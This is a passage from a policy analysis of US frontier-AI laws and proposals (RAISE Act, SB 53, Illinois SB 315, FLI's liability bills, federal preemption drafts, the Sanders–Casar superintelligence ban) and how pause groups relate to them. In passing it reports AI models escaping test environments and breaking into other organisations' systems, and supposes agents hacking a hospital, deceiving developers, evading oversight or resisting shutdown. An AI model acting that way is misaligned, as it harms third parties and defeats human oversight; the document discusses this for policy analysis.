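In New York, a governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the AI bill with a version nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the act on 19 December after agreeing on amendments with its sponsors, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million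 for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Hochul gave no public explanation. Phillips-Robins and Singer think she probably saw SB 53 as less likely to provoke the industry. President Trump was also preparing an executive order against state AI laws, which made it riskier for a state to go further than California.

The final act is still somewhat stronger than SB 53, according to policy analyst Justine Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. New York's attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to comply, and a new state office can write further transparency rules without new legislation.

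Large developers must also register with New York before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. This resembles a licence, but the state does not assess the model or decide whether the company may proceed. The company files its address, owners and contacts, and pays a share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with over $500 million in revenue could easily afford.

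Transformer lists labour groups, startups, investors and Geoffrey Hinton among RAISE's supporters, but no pause group. There seems to be no clear public record of any pause group's position on either version of the act.

### One dangerous model under each law

Suppose a developer operating in California and New York has $600 million in annual revenue and spends $150 million on computing power to train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Before release, its testers discover that the model can give expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon. The company's safeguards don't reliably block such help.

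| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it release the model? | No, if the risk is unreasonable | Yes, if its own framework allows it | No, if the risk is unreasonable | Yes, if its own framework allows it |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $15 million | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
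| Maximum fine, later violation | $45 million | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

SB 1047 would have required the company to keep the model off the market until it had reduced the risk to a reasonable level. The company could have kept training and testing the model, but its staff could not have used it for other work. If the company had released it anyway, the attorney general could have sued to have it withdrawn. The company could have been fined up to $15 million if someone had been hurt or if the release had posed an imminent threat to public safety. A model that helps people build biological weapons might well pose such a threat, though the company's lawyers would probably have argued that the threat was not imminent until someone tried to use the model.

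Under SB 53, the legality of the release would depend on the company's own framework. If the framework says that the company will not release models with this capability, a release would break the law and the company could be fined $1 million, about 0.17 per cent of its revenue. But the company could first change the framework to allow the release, and would then have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It would also have to publish a summary of the test results when it released the model, so customers and journalists would learn about the danger. Refusing to publish the summary, or lying about the risk, could bring further fines of up to $1 million per violation.

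If the company decided to use the model only internally, SB 53 would allow it. The Office of Emergency Services would receive a confidential summary of the risks but could not order the company to stop.

The original RAISE Act, like SB 1047, would have forbidden the release, with a fine of up to $10 million for ignoring the rule. As in California, the version that takes effect in 2027 lets the company release the model if its framework permits. The main difference is that New York's attorney general can ask a court to make the company follow its framework. A court order is more useful than a small fine if the framework is strict, but it doesn't help if the company has already weakened the framework.

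These bills do not necessarily give officials an early warning, because finding a dangerous capability in a test does not count as a reportable incident under SB 1047, SB 53 or the final RAISE Act. A reportable incident requires an event such as theft of the model's weights or a failure of the company's controls.

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ even on how they treat a real escape. A model might get out of its test environment and break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in 2026, without anyone being hurt. SB 1047 would have given the developer 72 hours to report this if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, though the company might still have to report the escape if the model had deceived its developers in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. New York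 copied SB 53's definitions, so its 72-hour deadline would not apply to an escape that fell outside them.

If the company earned $400 million in revenue instead of $600 million, SB 53 and the final RAISE Act would not require it to have a safety framework, although the model would be just as dangerous. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have treated the company the same at either revenue, because their coverage depended on what it spent on training.

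### Illinois and the bills that followed

Illinois adopted one of the provisions that California had dropped, a requirement for independent audits. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits do not begin until 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

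The Illinois audits answer one objection to SB 53, that outsiders cannot tell whether a company is keeping its promises. They do not answer the other objection, because Illinois closely follows the structure of the California and New York laws. An auditor can report that a company has ignored its framework but cannot require a better one. SB 1047's auditors would also have had to check whether the company was meeting the bill's safety duties, including the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

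Illinois's SB 315 adds whistleblower protections and prevents cities and counties from regulating AI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's law has a narrower ban, which covers local rules for frontier models. Chicago and San Francisco therefore cannot set stricter frontier-AI rules than their states, so campaigners cannot start by seeking a moratorium in either city.

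The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required yearly audits, so audits were probably not its main objection in 2024. At the signing, State Representative Daniel Didech compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, and said that governments had responded to those technologies with safeguards instead of bans. Pause groups would dispute the comparison, but it shows that lawmakers can present a transparency law as an alternative to a halt, not only as a step towards one.

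Michigan's HB 4668 would also require outside audits. Phillips-Robins and Singer counted Michigan and Utah among the states where lawmakers had introduced transparency bills that overlap with SB 53. Massachusetts senators have considered another frontier-AI bill, S. 2630. Neither Michigan nor Massachusetts had a comprehensive frontier-AI law when Illinois became the third state to enact one, and neither bill appears to have passed since. Michigan's bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the two-year session ends in December 2026.

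No pause group seems to have publicly supported or opposed the Illinois, Michigan or Massachusetts bills. Their silence is more significant for Illinois, where the bill became law with the backing of two of the companies these groups most want to stop. FLI had said after SB 53 that states would have to keep acting until there were strong federal standards, which implies general support for such laws but not for any particular bill.

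## 2023 to 2026: making developers liable for harm

The American state laws let officials fine a developer for breaking its own safety plan, but they provide no compensation to people injured by an AI model. Those people have to sue under ordinary injury law, which FLI wants to make much more favourable to them. FLI has worked on liability in more detail than any other group that wants a pause, first in a paper on European law in November 2023 and then in a model bill for American states in July 2026.

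### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that runs errands online. A customer asks it to find a cheap supplier of surgical gloves, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers to read its invoices. The break-in takes the hospital's records offline, so a surgeon operates without seeing a patient's list of allergies, and the patient is badly hurt.

Under negligence law, the patient has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The developer can answer that it tested the agent as thoroughly as its competitors test theirs. The patient's lawyers would then have to find a mistake in how the developer trained or tested the agent, using the developer's own records.

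Under product liability, the patient has to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The defect might be that nothing reliably stopped the agent from entering other people's computers. American courts often judge a design by asking whether a safer one was feasible, so a defect can be nearly as hard to prove as carelessness. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) points out that courts are also unsure whether an AI model is a product.

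Under strict liability, the patient only has to prove that the agent caused the injury. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where some risk remains however careful people are. The developer could still dispute the cause, for instance by arguing that the hospital should have had backups.

### The European directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It kept the negligence standard but helped victims in two ways, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had breached a duty of care, courts would presume that the breach had led to what the AI did, unless the company showed otherwise. Parliament had asked for more in 2020, when it voted for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI.

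FLI thought the directive would do little for people harmed by general-purpose models. In *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, Fernandez (2023) proposed strict liability for general-purpose systems above 10^23 FLOP, a threshold low enough to include Llama 2. Fernandez argued that disclosure would not help victims much, because even machine-learning experts cannot explain why a large model gave a particular answer. Judges would also struggle to decide how much care was enough, because the industry had no agreed standard.

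Fernandez also compared the terms of use of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five disclaimed liability for most kinds of damage, and four capped their payouts at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid. A small European company that built a product on one of these models might therefore have to compensate an injured customer in full and recover almost nothing from the developer. FLI wanted the law to void such limits and make the developer and the smaller company jointly liable.

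For narrow high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, FLI accepted a milder rule under which the developer would have to prove it had been careful. It opposed a general exemption for open-source models. It also wanted compensation for harm to society, citing a faked recording of a Slovak party leader that appeared two days before an election. This proposal was the weakest part of the paper, because it is unclear who would sue over a damaged election or how a court would calculate compensation.

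Work on the directive stopped while the EU finished the AI Act. In September 2024 a study by Parliament's research service recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and discussed combining fault-based and strict liability, which was close to FLI's position. But in February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal. It saw "no foreseeable agreement", and the technology industry was pressing for simpler rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI liability directive from consideration*. In May Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and in October the Commission formally withdrew it.

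In April 2025, the European consumer organisation BEUC and five other groups, including Mozilla, asked the European Commission to start work on new liability rules. BEUC's *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025) does not list FLI as a signatory. The EU revised its product liability rules in 2024 to include software, which gives Europeans a partial substitute. The revised rules apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. Victims must still show a defect, though a court can presume one if the technology makes it too difficult to prove.

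### FLI's model bill

FLI's next proposal was for American states. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would classify developing, training and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a decision normally left to judges. The bill goes well beyond SB 1047, which would have required only reasonable care from developers.

Under the bill, a company is a *frontier developer* if it has carried out or directed a training run above 10^26 FLOP and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The bill prints the FLOP figure in brackets so that each state can choose its own. It defines a frontier model as one that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and could cause a catastrophe. Companies that control the developer's daily AI work also count as frontier developers, but passive investors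 do not.

Under these definitions, a company that has done even one run above 10^26 FLOP is also liable for its smaller dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute's short summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives a narrower rule, under which the dangerous model itself must exceed the threshold. In either version, a company that never exceeds 10^26 FLOP is not liable under the Act, even if better algorithms let it build an equally dangerous model.

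Strict liability applies only to *catastrophic harm*, which means any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness in 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within 12 months

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models, so 100 separate fatal accidents in a year would meet the threshold. Below that number, families would have to rely on negligence or product liability claims. The bill sets no numeric threshold for infrastructure disruption, so lawyers would probably argue most about what counts as significant.

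Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, and the developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own. Victims would still have to prove that the developer's model caused the disaster, which could be impossible if an attacker ran a downloaded model on a private computer and then destroyed it.

All frontier developers in a model's *chain of development* are *jointly and severally* liable, which means victims can collect the full amount from any one of them. The chain includes the maker of the original model, anyone that substantially retrained it and anyone that released its weights. A developer that has paid can then seek *contribution*, a payment from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm. A court would consider what each developer added to the model's capabilities, its part in how people came to use the model, and how closely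 its actions were connected to the harm.

Cloud providers, resellers, users, universities and companies that build products on someone else's model are exempt, unless they are affiliated with a frontier developer. Contracts that make exempt parties cover a frontier developer's losses are void. The exemption is a considerable change from 2023, when FLI wanted companies further down the chain to share liability. It also gives thousands of startups less reason to oppose the bill.

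A developer that publishes weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that occur within five years of the release, including those caused by altered versions. It is unclear how this clause fits with the bill's general rule, which has no five-year limit and already covers anyone who releases weights. If a court treated the clause as the only rule for open models, Meta would not be liable for catastrophes that occurred more than five years after it published a model, while OpenAI would remain liable for a closed model for as long as anyone used it. FLI is very unlikely to have wanted this, since it considers published weights more dangerous.

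Victims could sue alone or as a group within six years of discovering the injury. The state attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if the harm involved critical infrastructure. For a large developer, the damages would matter far more than the penalties.

FLI published a second bill for smaller harms, such as the injury to the hospital patient. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would classify frontier models as products. A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether people could realistically have stopped the model, how well the developer had guarded against misuse and theft, and how the developer had tested the model before release. Developers would have to keep records of all this for six years. If records were missing, the court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case, making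 a defect much easier to prove.

Under this bill, distributors and anyone that uses or integrates a frontier model can be jointly liable if their actions helped cause the harm. This contradicts FLI's promise, in its summary of the bill, that liability falls only on frontier developers and not on startups. A state that wanted to protect small companies would have to rewrite the joint liability provision.

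### Who pays after a $2 billion disaster

Suppose developer A trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and publishes its weights. Two years later, developer B, which has also done a training run of that size, removes the refusals from A's model, improves its hacking ability and publishes the result. Criminals use B's version to sabotage factory machinery, causing $2 billion in property damage within a year.

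The damage exceeds $1 billion, so the ARCH Act applies. The damage occurred within five years of A's release, and A could easily have foreseen that someone would remove the refusals. A court finds A responsible for 70 per cent of the harm and B for 30 per cent, based on how much each contributed to it, not on how careless each was. The table shows what happens if B can pay, if B is insolvent, and if B is insolvent but the law makes each developer liable only for its own share.

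| | B can pay | B is insolvent | B is insolvent, separate shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finally pays | $1.4 billion | $2 billion | $1.4 billion |
| B finally pays | $0.6 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Victims receive | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1.4 billion |

The Act makes A and B jointly liable, so the victims can demand the whole $2 billion from A. A can then claim $600 million from B, but if B has no money, A bears that loss. If the court had divided responsibility the other way, A would still pay $2 billion, although its own share would be only $600 million.

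B would often be a small company that had never trained a frontier model. The Act would then exempt B, and A could not claim contribution from B under it. A could try to recover something under ordinary negligence law, but it would have to expect to pay for almost any harm that strangers caused with its weights. This could discourage developers from publishing weights nearly as much as the ban that Holly Elmore demanded outside Meta in 2023.

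### How liability could stop a training run

A group that wants a halt would favour strict liability mainly because it affects how much of a dangerous activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. Fernandez notes this effect in a footnote to the 2023 paper, quoting a 2021 report by Buiten, de Streel and Peitz. Under negligence law, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it has no financial reason to do less of the activity.

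In a hypothetical case, a developer expects a new model to earn a profit of $500 million. Even with reasonable care, the model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $50 billion in damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion. Under negligence law, a developer that takes reasonable care is not liable for that damage, so it trains the model. Under strict liability, it can expect to lose $500 million and would do better to make the model safer or cancel it.

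Insurance would make the developer face this cost earlier. An insurer would want at least $1 billion to cover the risk in full, and the developer would have to pay that before it earned anything. If a law required insurance and no insurer would sell it, the developer could not legally go ahead, just as if a regulator had refused to grant it a licence.

FLI describes the ARCH Act as an incentive to make models safe before release, and does not present liability as a way to halt AI. The bill does not require insurance. But FLI's summary claims that a single failure of frontier AI could be too large for any insurer to cover. If that is right, compulsory insurance for the full damage would stop frontier development until somebody could show that the risk was much smaller.

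The effect on real companies is less certain, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Developers will tend to believe low estimates of the danger and high estimates of the profit. A company that hopes to earn trillions of dollars from superintelligence might accept an expected loss of several billion.

### What damages cannot deter

A company cannot pay more than it owns. If the developer in the example has $20 billion in assets, it can lose at most $20 billion from a disaster that would cost $50 billion. Its expected loss falls from $1 billion to $400 million, which is less than the $500 million profit, so it trains the model after all. A poorer company has even less reason to hold back. The ARCH Act at least makes it difficult for a rich company to put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with little money, because the parent is also liable if it manages that work.

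Compulsory insurance is the usual answer to this problem, because an insurer would charge for the damage that the developer could not pay for. The United States has required nuclear operators to have financial cover since 1957, but this is an awkward precedent for pause groups because Congress wanted to encourage companies to build reactors and limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. AI companies would probably ask for a similar limit, which would bring back the original problem for the largest disasters.

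Liability insurance gives neither developers nor insurers a financial reason to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been far worse. If an AI agent escaped and did $10 million in damage, for example, a court could also charge the developer for the risk that the same failure would have killed millions of people. Courts could then penalise developers for risking extinction before it happened. But judges would have to estimate that risk, and they could never apply the rule if the first serious accident killed everyone.

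Liability for ordinary disasters could still reduce the risk of extinction, because some precautions work against both. Better test environments, for example, would make it harder for an agent to hack a hospital and for a more powerful model to escape. They would help less against a model that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist its developers.

Liability may also discourage companies from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls liability after the event inadequate and in some respects "perverse" as the only way to govern frontier AI, because society relies on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic. It draws on industries such as nuclear energy and aviation to argue that thorough documentation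 reduces the liability of responsible developers.

Which of them is right depends partly on the liability rule. In a negligence case, a report warning of a danger can help the company show that it was careful, or help the victim show that the company ignored the warning. Under the ARCH Act, the report would matter much less, because the developer has to pay whether or not it was careful. FLI never treated liability as a replacement for safety rules, and in its 2023 paper it called requirements before release crucial for preventing catastrophe.

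Under the ARCH Act, the attorney general could seek a court order as well as penalties. But the bill makes developers liable only after a catastrophe, so a court would probably not use it to stop a training run before one.

### Other liability bills and the objections to them

No pause group seems to have publicly endorsed any liability bill except FLI's own in 2025 or 2026. This is surprising for PauseAI, whose proposal has long included making developers liable for crimes committed with their models.

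The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products throughout the United States. People could sue over problems such as a defective design or a missing warning, and developers could not use contracts to escape liability. Durbin had previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents spoke about children harmed by chatbots. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists 12 endorsers, including trial lawyers, parents' groups and the youth-led organisation Encode AI, but no pause group.

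Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objected that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* warned that this bill might violate companies' right to due process, because it would allow lawsuits over harm that occurred before it became law. FLI's product liability bill avoids this problem by covering only harm that occurs after it takes effect, though the model that causes the harm can be older.

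In Illinois, OpenAI supported a bill that would have done the opposite of the ARCH Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), introduced in February 2026, would have protected frontier developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements.

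OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anthropic supported SB 3261, which combined published safety plans with liability for harm to children. Neither bill seems to have become law. In July, Illinois enacted a different frontier-AI law, SB 315, which includes yearly audits.

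Weil has also worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. Such bills have had little success so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state laws up to June 2026, found that the strictest proposals had made little progress, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had passed. FLI published the ARCH Act after most legislatures had finished their work for the year, and no state appears to have taken it up yet.

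Congress became more interested in liability in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill is close to PauseAI's demand but covers only one kind of crime. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The hospital patient is a third party because they never used the agent or agreed to its terms.

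Economists object more generally that strict liability could lead a developer to cancel a model that would have done more good than harm. The developer receives only part of the model's benefit, since customers and the public also gain, but would have to pay for all of the harm. Pause groups would accept that loss because they think the models they want to stop could kill everyone. A legislator who doesn't share this fear has more reason to prefer a negligence rule, or to limit strict liability to the largest disasters, as the ARCH Act does.

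## 2026: federal standards, state preemption and bills to ban superintelligence

Congress could override the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with a single act. Between May 2025 and June 2026, supporters of preemption tried four times to limit what states may do about AI, at first offering nothing in return. By September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a federal power to block the release of unsafe models, which would go further than any of the three state laws.

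### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main budget bill by a single vote. One provision would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, without setting federal rules to replace theirs. Congress had almost never done this before, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that the ban would probably cancel more than 200 state laws.

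The Senate can pass budget bills by a simple majority, but every provision in them has to affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of receiving $500 million in new broadband funding. A state that took any of this money and then regulated AI also risked its share of a $42.5 billion broadband fund. The ban would have put the most pressure on rural states, which tend to regulate less. Montana's broadband money equals 22 per cent of its state budget, compared with 0.3 per cent in New York. New York, where the legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, could more easily have refused the money and kept its law.

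FLI lobbied against the ban. Jason Van Beek, its head of government affairs and a former Senate aide, told Obsolete that even senators were surprised when the provision survived the procedural review. More than 140 civil society groups and dozens of Republican governors and attorneys general also opposed the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt an instrument". With so many opponents, it is hard to say how much FLI's lobbying mattered.

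Supporters tried to save the ban by cutting it to five years and exempting child-safety laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Fewer senators opposed the ban than voted to remove it, because its supporters, including Cruz, joined the majority once they had lost.

Later that year, Congress considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill but dropped it. In December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to withhold broadband money from states with "burdensome" ones. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Opponents were challenging the order itself in court by June 2026, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*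 (Office of Senator Michael Moore, 2026).

### The House draft of June 2026

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was one of the ban's main supporters in the House, but he had told a conference in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing". On 4 June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of a federal alternative, the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

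In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, as California already requires. They would have to explain how they judge whether a model could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, and address the risks of internal use, including that a model evades oversight. These duties are similar to those in California's SB 53, but the maximum penalty would be $1 million a day instead of $1 million per violation. For three years, only Congress could add to them.

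The distinction between development and deployment matters to pause groups because a halt is a limit on development. Under the draft, no state could order a halt or adopt PauseAI's proposed ban on training with copyrighted material. A state might still be able to forbid the release of a dangerous model, since release is a form of deployment. But Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the draft does not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules that replaced those laws.

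Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had criticised SB 53 as too weak, called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but said a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts.

On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) sent Congress a letter against the draft. They worried mainly about the draft's effect on laws covering child abuse images, copyright, privacy and discrimination, and they expected technology companies to use the provision in court against laws it was not meant to cover. Legislators can share these concerns without believing that AI could kill everyone, so pause groups that want to keep state powers have far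 more allies on preemption than on a halt.

### The Senate draft and the exchange it offers

In September 2026, the concessions needed to secure preemption grew again. Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) says that a large part of their motivation was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction.

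The senators published no text. The terms come from a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks, which Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises. The bill had three main parts:

- a duty of care, under which developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks
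- a federal power to block the release of certain models that the government judged unsafe, which a company could challenge in federal court
- preemption of state AI laws

The negotiators had not settled how strong the blocking power would be or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts who would test and verify their models. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats, which leaves out loss of control, the risk that pause groups fear most.

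Suppose a company finds that its new model can help someone make a biological weapon. SB 53 lets the company release the model if the company's own framework allows it. Under the Senate draft, federal officials could block the release, and the company would have to persuade a judge to overturn their decision. But if federal officials chose not to block it, states might no longer have the power to do so. The draft's reported terms also would not stop the company from using the model internally or training a stronger one.

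A power to block releases would create part of a licensing system. Companies could release models unless an official objected, but the government would need staff who can test frontier models and the legal authority to act on the results. Congress could later extend that authority to training.

In return, campaigners would lose state laws that cannot keep a dangerous model off the market, and the chance to pass stronger ones. That chance matters because states have kept adding to their laws. In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813, under which a state agency will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to be able to shut a model down, as SB 1047 would have. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants Congress to include this "kill switch" requirement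 in a federal law.

The power to block models is also useful only if the administration is willing to use it. Trump told the UN General Assembly that month that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A government that sees AI as a race against China might seldom block an American model, but preemption would take effect even if officials never used their new power. A pause group could reduce this risk by asking for preemption to expire after a few years, as in the House draft, or to begin only once the federal testing system works.

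The talks soon ran into disputes over how far the bill should go, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. By 29 September the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said that the two parties still had no agreement and that his committee could not take up a bill until after the November election.

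### The coalition letter of 16 September

While the senators were still negotiating, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune, the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and the rest of the Senate. Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, sets out what they called the minimum for any federal law on frontier AI:

- The government, not AI companies, must set binding and enforceable safety standards.
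- Independent evaluators must examine advanced models, and these evaluations must be mandatory.
- Federal rules must be a floor, so that states can add stricter ones.

The Senate draft clearly failed the third condition. It might have met the first, depending on who decided what the duty of care required. Whether it met the second depended on who would run the tests, which was unresolved. The signatories also wanted evaluation before a company deploys a model internally, a step that a power over releases does not cover.

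FLI signed the letter, but PauseAI US, ControlAI, PauseAI and Stop AI did not. MIRI did not sign as an organisation, though Malo Bourgon signed as an individual and gave MIRI as his affiliation. Other individual signatories included Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development.

ControlAI's absence from the letter fits its view that half-measures distract from a ban, but the organisers may not have asked it. The same is true of PauseAI US. FLI accepted a minimum well below its own 2023 safety standards, and the letter does not mention a pause.

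The signatories agreed that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Besides AI safety groups, they included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. FLI had therefore helped to put its central warning before the Senate with the signatures of organisations that mostly work on other subjects, but it had to leave out the call for a halt to get them to sign.

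### A ban and a regulator in one bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, by contrast, put the halt first. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

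S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, was more cautious than the immediate ban Sanders and Casar want. It would have set up a federal programme to test advanced AI and propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The options could have included nationalisation, according to the text on congress.wiki.

To justify the ban, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if their systems became too dangerous to handle safely, and a similar commitment Anthropic made in 2023. Sanders argued that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour these promises, even after their models had broken into other companies' systems.

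The bill would affect a company that was planning a large training run in several stages:

1. The company would have to stop work immediately on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that this pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.
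2. The company would then need a charter from the department, in effect a licence to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit a plan before development.
3. The department would monitor the system throughout its life for dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and supervise their removal.
4. The company would need final approval before releasing the system to the public.
5. If the system turned out to be superintelligent, the department would supervise its destruction.

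Anyone who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The permanent ban is close to what ControlAI and FLI ultimately want, although it would apply only in the United States. The charters, plans and approvals make up the licensing system that pause groups have wanted since 2023. Under the pause, companies could not resume advanced work until that system existed.

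However, the pause would end when the department was ready, whether or not anyone had learned to control more powerful systems. An administration that disliked the pause could end it sooner by hiring quickly and writing weak rules. The pause could also last for years if Congress did not fund the department or the Senate did not confirm its leaders. PauseAI's condition, that people must know how to build such systems safely, is harder to define in law but closer to the reason for pausing.

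The ban would outlast the pause, so its definition of superintelligence matters more. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. On the same day, OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Many researchers use that term for something close to what the summary described, so the summary's definition might have banned a product already on sale. According to Stan, the introduced bill has a narrower test, which requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count.

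The rules on early warning signs could still reach current models. Casar said the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Existing models can deceive people in at least some tests, so the ban, read strictly, would cover most frontier models. However, Stan reports that the sponsors' summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The department would probably have to decide what level of these abilities triggers the ban.

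### Who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill

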